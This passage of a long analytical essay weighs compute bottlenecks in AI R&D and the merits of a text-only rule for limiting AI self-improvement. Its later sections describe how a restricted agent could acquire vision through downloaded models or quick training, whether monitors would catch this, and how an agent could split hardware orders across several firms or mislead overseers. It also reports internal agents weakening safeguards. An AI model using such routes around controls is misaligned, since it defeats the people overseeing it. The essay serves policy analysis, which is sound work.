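It is also unclear how much of the acceleration came from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR's 80% doesn't account for this, and Tadepalli calculates that including it brings AI's share below 50%. In Redwood's model, overall progress doubles if labour becomes 2.5 times faster and experiment compute is also 2.5 times what it would have been. With faster labour alone, progress would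 be only 1.4 times faster.

If Tadepalli is right, physical work has already contributed a good part of the speed-up, because somebody had to make and install those processors. In that case, a text-only system that took over all the research without getting more compute would accelerate progress less than Anthropic's recent record suggests.

### Algorithms compared with hardware

Much of the case for fast progress on existing hardware rests on how quickly algorithms have improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every four to five months. According to Epoch AI's explanation of the method, researchers put models' results on many benchmarks onto one scale, then use each model's training compute to estimate statistically how much of the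 improvement came from compute and how much from better software.

Anthropic's figures point in the same direction. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If algorithms drove 90% of progress instead of Redwood's two thirds, a labour acceleration of 3.9 would be enough to double the overall pace.

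These findings concern the compute used to train a model. They don't show that companies could have found the better algorithms without a lot of compute for experiments. A company might try 500 ideas on a large cluster, keep five, and then train an impressive model on a small part of that cluster. The research behind the model would have depended on far more hardware than the training run did. Kaplan also writes that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

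Some algorithms also work better at larger scale, so past growth in compute may have inflated the measured gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with three times as much compute as its 2025 model. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 3.3 times as much compute as the new model used. At the 2025 scale, however, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones, which makes the growth rate about a quarter lower. Davidson expects the real effect to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, during which compute doesn't grow much. Companies haven't published the data needed to confirm this.

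The most recent data are harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's record of how well 13 of its base models predict the company's code. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February, it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. Better algorithms could explain this, but so could larger training runs or more training data that resembles OpenAI's code. The loss curve alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is only weak evidence about what a fixed cluster could achieve.

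### Erdil and Barnett's argument

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they calculate that R&D accounts for about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. On these figures, a company with a very capable AI would earn more by automating offices and shops than by automating laboratories.

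They give two reasons to doubt that AI R&D is an exception. The first is the compute bottleneck. They use an estimate from US manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. They think this is enough to end a software-only acceleration before efficiency has improved tenfold. After that, somebody has to do the physical work of obtaining more GPUs, and AI could speed this up only if companies used it throughout the chip supply chain.

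Their second reason is that research requires more than reasoning. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done with language, logic and mathematics alone. The others included preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. They found a similar pattern in other research jobs, many of which required physical presence or skilled use of software with a graphical interface. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

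The argument about skills is convincing for medicine but much weaker for AI R&D. In Epoch AI's own later list of AI R&D tasks, repairing hardware is the only kind of work that clearly requires hands. AI companies can also let agents use typed commands instead of graphical interfaces. Humans could keep doing the most physical research jobs for decades without delaying an automated AI researcher.

Erdil and Barnett also observe that automating much of the programming in R&D had not led to a dramatic acceleration. They wrote this in early 2025, when coding agents were far less capable. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against their observation, at least in AI research. The argument about chips has held up better. If ρ is near −0.4, AI would have to work across the wider economy, including factories and power plants, before its own progress could continue quickly.

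### Waiting for the outside world

Some economists and AI researchers have a more general reason to expect slow progress. They argue that important steps have to wait for something outside the computer, however good the thinking is. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which AI and other machines gradually take over more tasks, but the tasks left to people are "weak links" that limit output. Automation accelerates growth in the model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. They calibrated the model on historical data for the whole economy, so it is a poor guide to a single company where most of the tasks are digital. It is more relevant to the third feedback loop, in which one scarce material or overbooked factory can delay everything else.

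CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop with researchers from AI companies, government and universities, calls one version of this concern serial experimentation. Each attempt has to finish before anyone can plan the next, as in the development of a chip process, so adding experts doesn't shorten the sequence. This slows AI R&D less than most sciences because its experiments run on computers, and the small ones finish within hours. The concern applies more strongly once an AI excels at AI research and turns to other fields. It might still need months of real-world trials to become good at chemistry or robot control, unless simulations or automated laboratories could replace most of them.

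CSET describes four ways in which automation might develop:

- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more of the work, each advance speeds up the next, and the remaining bottlenecks soon disappear.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the work, but improvements become harder to find and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some activities, but others hold back the whole. CSET's examples of the others are devising new research programmes and operating data centres.
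- **Expanding pie.** People keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

CSET's two examples of bottlenecks under Amdahl's law are very different. Devising a research programme involves only text and could be automated once models have good enough judgement. Operating a data centre will require people for physical work until robots can do it, but that work can go on in parallel and needs relatively few people. Forecasters who treat both as "the part AI can't do" would probably overestimate how long devising research programmes will remain a bottleneck and how much operating data centres matters.

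Participants at the workshop also found that evidence rarely settled the argument, because people who expect a wall can say that the tasks automated so far were the easy ones, while people who expect an explosion can say that each apparent wall is a temporary problem with the tools. Physical bottlenecks are somewhat easier to check. For example, if compute is holding research back, doubling a research group's compute should noticeably increase its output, while doubling its AI agents should help much less.

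### Which milestones need eyes or hands

For forecasts, it helps to separate milestones an AI could reach on existing hardware from those that require somebody to build something.

| Milestone | Does the AI need eyes or hands? | Physical work it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI researcher | No, at least for research on text models | Maintaining existing clusters |
| AI doubles the overall pace of progress | No | Maintenance, and possibly more processors for experiments |
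| A 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year on existing hardware | No | Maintenance |
| A chip designed entirely by AI is in use | Not for most of the design | An existing chip factory and a test laboratory |
| AI companies have twice as many chips | No, if people do the work | Chip factories, construction and power supply |
| The chip supply chain runs without people | Yes, both | Robots for mining, transport, construction, manufacturing and repairs |

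OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 belongs in the first row. Physical work is no reason to expect the company to miss that date. The main things its agents still lack are reliability and judgement. Forecasts for this milestone should depend on how fast these improve, and on whether the company is willing to let an AI make decisions that people make now.

The milestones lower in the table would come later even if everything went well. If OpenAI meets its goal in March 2028 and the automated researcher immediately designs a better chip, the first of these chips would enter service around spring 2029 on Jalapeño's schedule. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 12 more months to make as many new chips as already exist, so production would reach that point in 2030. A new factory would take years and might not add to supply before the early 2030s. Meanwhile,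 the software loop could fit four successive three-month training runs into the first year. So if software can greatly accelerate progress on existing hardware, most of the acceleration might happen before AI-designed chips are available in large numbers.

Compute would keep growing in the meantime, because people would still be installing chips and finishing data centres that companies had ordered in 2026 and 2027. In Redwood's model, tripling the compute for experiments would make algorithmic progress about 1.6 times faster, even with no improvement in AI labour. Companies place these orders years before the hardware is ready, so factory bookings and grid connection agreements are probably a better guide to the hardware available in 2029 than any benchmark of AI research.

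## Whether keeping AI text-only would slow its self-improvement

Building factories and power supplies takes years. Forecasters mostly treat this delay as an obstacle, but for someone worried about losing control of AI, it gives people time to notice a problem and respond. That time is the attraction of modality restriction, which means deliberately building or deploying an AI without certain modalities so that it can do less.

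### The case for a text-only rule

If an AI company kept its research agents text-only, they would receive no camera feeds or screenshots and couldn't click through graphical interfaces or send commands to robots. They could still write and run code.

An agent restricted to text would have fewer ways to act in the world. Many websites and programs have no text interface, so it would have more trouble spending money or using other people's systems. It couldn't watch a server room through a security camera. To get anything built, moved or repaired, it would have to write to a person, who could ask why or refuse. The restriction is also fairly easy to check, since it is much easier for an auditor to find out whether a model accepts images than whether it has good values.

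Hardly anyone seems to have argued for this in detail. Its closest relatives restrict other things:

- In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined "oracle" AI, which only answers questions.
- In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described a future with many specialised AI services instead of one general agent.
- In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own.

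These proposals limit an AI's freedom to act, its breadth or its goals. A general coding agent with a command line fits none of them, even if it never processes an image. A model that only detects fractures in X-rays needs vision but would fit all three reasonably well. The arguments for narrow or non-agentic AI therefore don't apply to text-only AI. DeepSeek and Tencent have released capable text-only models, but not as a safety measure.

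Text is also a powerful way to act. Armstrong and colleagues warned that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might manipulate the people who read its answers. A modern agent can send commands as well as answers.

### What the rule would remove

In the top four layers of AI R&D, from choosing experiments to analysing results, losing charts, images and screenshots would matter mainly for research on image and video models. It would have little effect on chip design.

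People do the work in the physical layers whether or not the agents have vision, so the text-only rule would start to matter there only once robots became good enough to take over.

A proposal to slow self-improvement most needs to affect the software feedback loop, which runs almost entirely on text. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an internal Anthropic test in which Claude has to make training code run as fast as possible. The test requires only code and a timer. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. An experienced researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

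Anthropic also examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a poor detour. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for a model six months older. Because the sample included only moments when the person had gone wrong, the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than people overall. But the increase suggests that models' research judgement is improving too, and a ban on images would do little to prevent that.

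As a rough estimate from Redwood's model of AI progress, if losing images made all research labour a fifth less productive, algorithmic progress would slow by about 12%, and a year's worth of advances would take roughly seven weeks longer. The assumed productivity loss is probably too pessimistic, since text-only models did about as well as Kimi K3 on Tencent's engineering tasks. Keeping AI text-only could even speed up progress slightly, since training on images can weaken a model's ability with text.

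### How a text-only system could get vision

An agent that does AI research has the skills to get around the rule, because people build vision models by writing and running machine-learning code. It has three main options:

- **Use an existing vision model as a translation tool.** The agent needs access to one, and companies have published many that anyone can download.
- **Connect a vision component to a language model.** The agent needs a copy of the language model, a published vision component, and a collection of images with descriptions.
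- **Train a vision model from scratch.** This takes far more images and computing power, but researchers have published the methods.

The middle option takes little compute. In 2023, Haotian Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, by connecting a published vision component to a published language model with 13 billion parameters. The training took about a day on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 such GPUs could do that much work in about seven seconds. Training a modern system that needed a hundred times as much compute would take the same cluster about 12 minutes.

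Robot control is even less of a barrier if somebody has already connected the robot, as the *SEAR* simulations showed with DeepSeek's text-only model. An agent can control a robot because it has permission to send commands, and restricting the model to text doesn't remove that permission.

All this takes a few days of work and a few thousand GPU-hours, which is trivial next to what a leading company already uses for research, so the time and computing power required do little to support the rule. A supporter could also reply that the work leaves visible traces.

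The argument that this work would leave traces is stronger. The agent would have to download a model or gather image files, load image-processing software, and run a training job. Any of these steps would stand out at a company that allowed no image work on its research cluster, and a simple monitoring program could look for them. They would be harder to spot at a company that also trains multimodal products, because hundreds of legitimate jobs would look the same. Monitoring may also be less reliable when it matters most, since some of OpenAI's internal agents have already weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

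A vision model also needs images. An agent can generate practice images with a drawing program, but it can't see a room without access to a camera there. Controlling access to cameras and sensors is therefore more durable than banning image input, but it doesn't block charts, screenshots and scanned papers, because these are ordinary files.

To enforce a text-only rule, a company would have to keep vision models and image data off the cluster, block downloads, and have people approve training runs. An agent under these limits could do little AI research without supervision, whether or not it had vision. The limits on tools and computing power would therefore slow self-improvement, and the ban on images would add very little to the slowdown.

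The agent's developer could add vision to the next model, as DeepSeek did in September, so the agent might not need to get around the rule.

### What the rule would cost

If every model had to be text-only, doctors couldn't ask one for a second opinion on a scan. Blind people, who use multimodal assistants to read labels and find out what is in front of them, would have to go back to older and less capable tools. Robot makers would need separate vision systems and would lose the benefit of a model that learns from images and language together.

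Customers also pay for vision. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the results it advertised included rebuilding three-dimensional objects from pictures and analysing financial information in scanned documents (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). A company that refused to offer such features would lose business to one that did.

A company could avoid most of these drawbacks by restricting only its internal research agents to text while selling multimodal models to everyone else. But it would still have excellent vision models on its own servers, and the restricted agents might be able to access them with a single command.

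Rivals might not comply either. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a verified pause in AI development, but warns that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A text-only rule has a milder version of this problem. A company that followed it would give up little in the software loop, so it would lose only a little research speed relative to its rivals. It would lose customers if the rule covered its products. Outsiders could test whether a product accepts images, but they couldn't easily check whether the company's internal agents do.

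### Other ways to slow the loop

Developers and governments have several other levers, which differ in what they would affect:

| What to limit | Effect on the software loop | Effect on physical expansion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modalities | Very small | Keeps people involved once robots could replace them | Agents can get vision through tools |
| Tools and permissions | Potentially large | Can block orders and robot commands | Depends on good monitoring, and slows the company down |
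| Compute | Large if research depends heavily on experiments | Reduces the reason to build more | Better algorithms get more from the same chips |
| Training data | Uncertain | Little | Models can learn the same skills from other material |
| Overall capability | Potentially large | Indirect | Hard to measure |

Limiting what AI agents are permitted to do would slow self-improvement most directly, and more quickly than any plausible ban on images. A company could let agents propose and write experiments but require a person to approve each large training run. In August, OpenAI's security restrictions on its Astra model sharply reduced reinforcement learning on such models within a week, although other models took up much of the computing power.

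Limits on compute come in two forms. A limit on the operations used to train a single model gets looser over time, because companies learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen under a threshold of 10^26 operations. A limit on the total number of chips available for research is harder to get around. In Redwood's model, halving that number would slow algorithmic progress more than twice as much as losing images would under the pessimistic estimate.

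### Removing training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot recently tested how much a developer can achieve by leaving things out of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Kimi's technical blog. As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because it planned to publish the weights, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

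It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal and 33.3% for Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

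The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Publishing the weights weakens the measure further, because Moonshot can't recall them and others can train the missing material back in.

Leaving out images would remove an ability more completely than this did. A model that has never trained on images can't interpret them at all, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro can still hack. But the model could still build a vision system if it knew how to program and train models, and a developer that wants an AI researcher can't leave that knowledge out.

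A developer that wanted to slow self-improvement could instead remove material about AI research. The Kimi result suggests that the model would keep much of its ability to do AI research, since a large part of that work is ordinary programming and statistics. Anthropic has already tried to limit Claude Fable 5's AI research ability directly, but the model still did a lot of the engineering in Epoch AI's test.

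### A limit on overall capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI may become, whatever its modalities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives people's control over the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

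Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

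This limit is close to the opposite of a text-only rule. It would restrict a model's ability to predict text, which the software loop depends on, and would apply whether or not the model has vision. A text-only system could be the first to reach it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as a measure the week before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that it would be a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because companies have gained so much from using compute more efficiently. An algorithm that gets more out of the same chips should improve the perplexity score.

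Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that perplexity depends only on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It misses whatever the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use a combined capability score:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
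| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss despite a 22-point difference in capability, much of which came from reinforcement learning.

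Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as good, with almost no downside. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

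In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, particularly if a limit pushed companies to concentrate on everything except pretraining. Even a 25% reduction in speed would slow progress more than banning images is likely to.

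Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI R&D. Tracking the speed-up directly would be more useful for this purpose than restricting modalities, because it should reveal if a text-only system were accelerating research threefold, which a check for image input would miss.

### Keeping people in the physical steps

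A restriction could do more good where software gains turn into physical power. Of the three feedback loops, chip production is the one where robots could eventually replace most of the people. A company could forbid its research agents to send commands to robots, factory machines or construction equipment, and require people to approve orders for hardware. The robots could keep their own vision and control software. This rule would limit an AI's permissions rather than confine it to text, but it would still stop the AI from expanding its own hardware without people's help, which is the main thing supporters of a text-only rule want.

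Such a rule would disrupt little now, because robots do so little of this work. It would be harder to introduce once companies relied on AI-run factories, so the best time to adopt it is probably before robots can do the work well.

Keeping AI text-only would also leave some gaps. People can stop a project only if they understand what it is. If an agent orders electrical transformers from one firm, orders racks from another and hires electricians through a third, each firm receives a normal order and has no reason to refuse. To stop the project, somebody would need to see all the orders together and have the authority to cancel them. The agent might also persuade or mislead that person, and it can do both in writing.

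The rule also would not protect against harm done through existing computers. Hacking doesn't require seeing or handling anything, so an agent could break into other companies' systems long before the first new chip came back from the factory.

The people who maintain a cluster would have limited control over a text-only system, because with enough spare servers a training run could continue for weeks or months after they stopped making repairs. They could cut the power in minutes, but they could also do that to a multimodal system.
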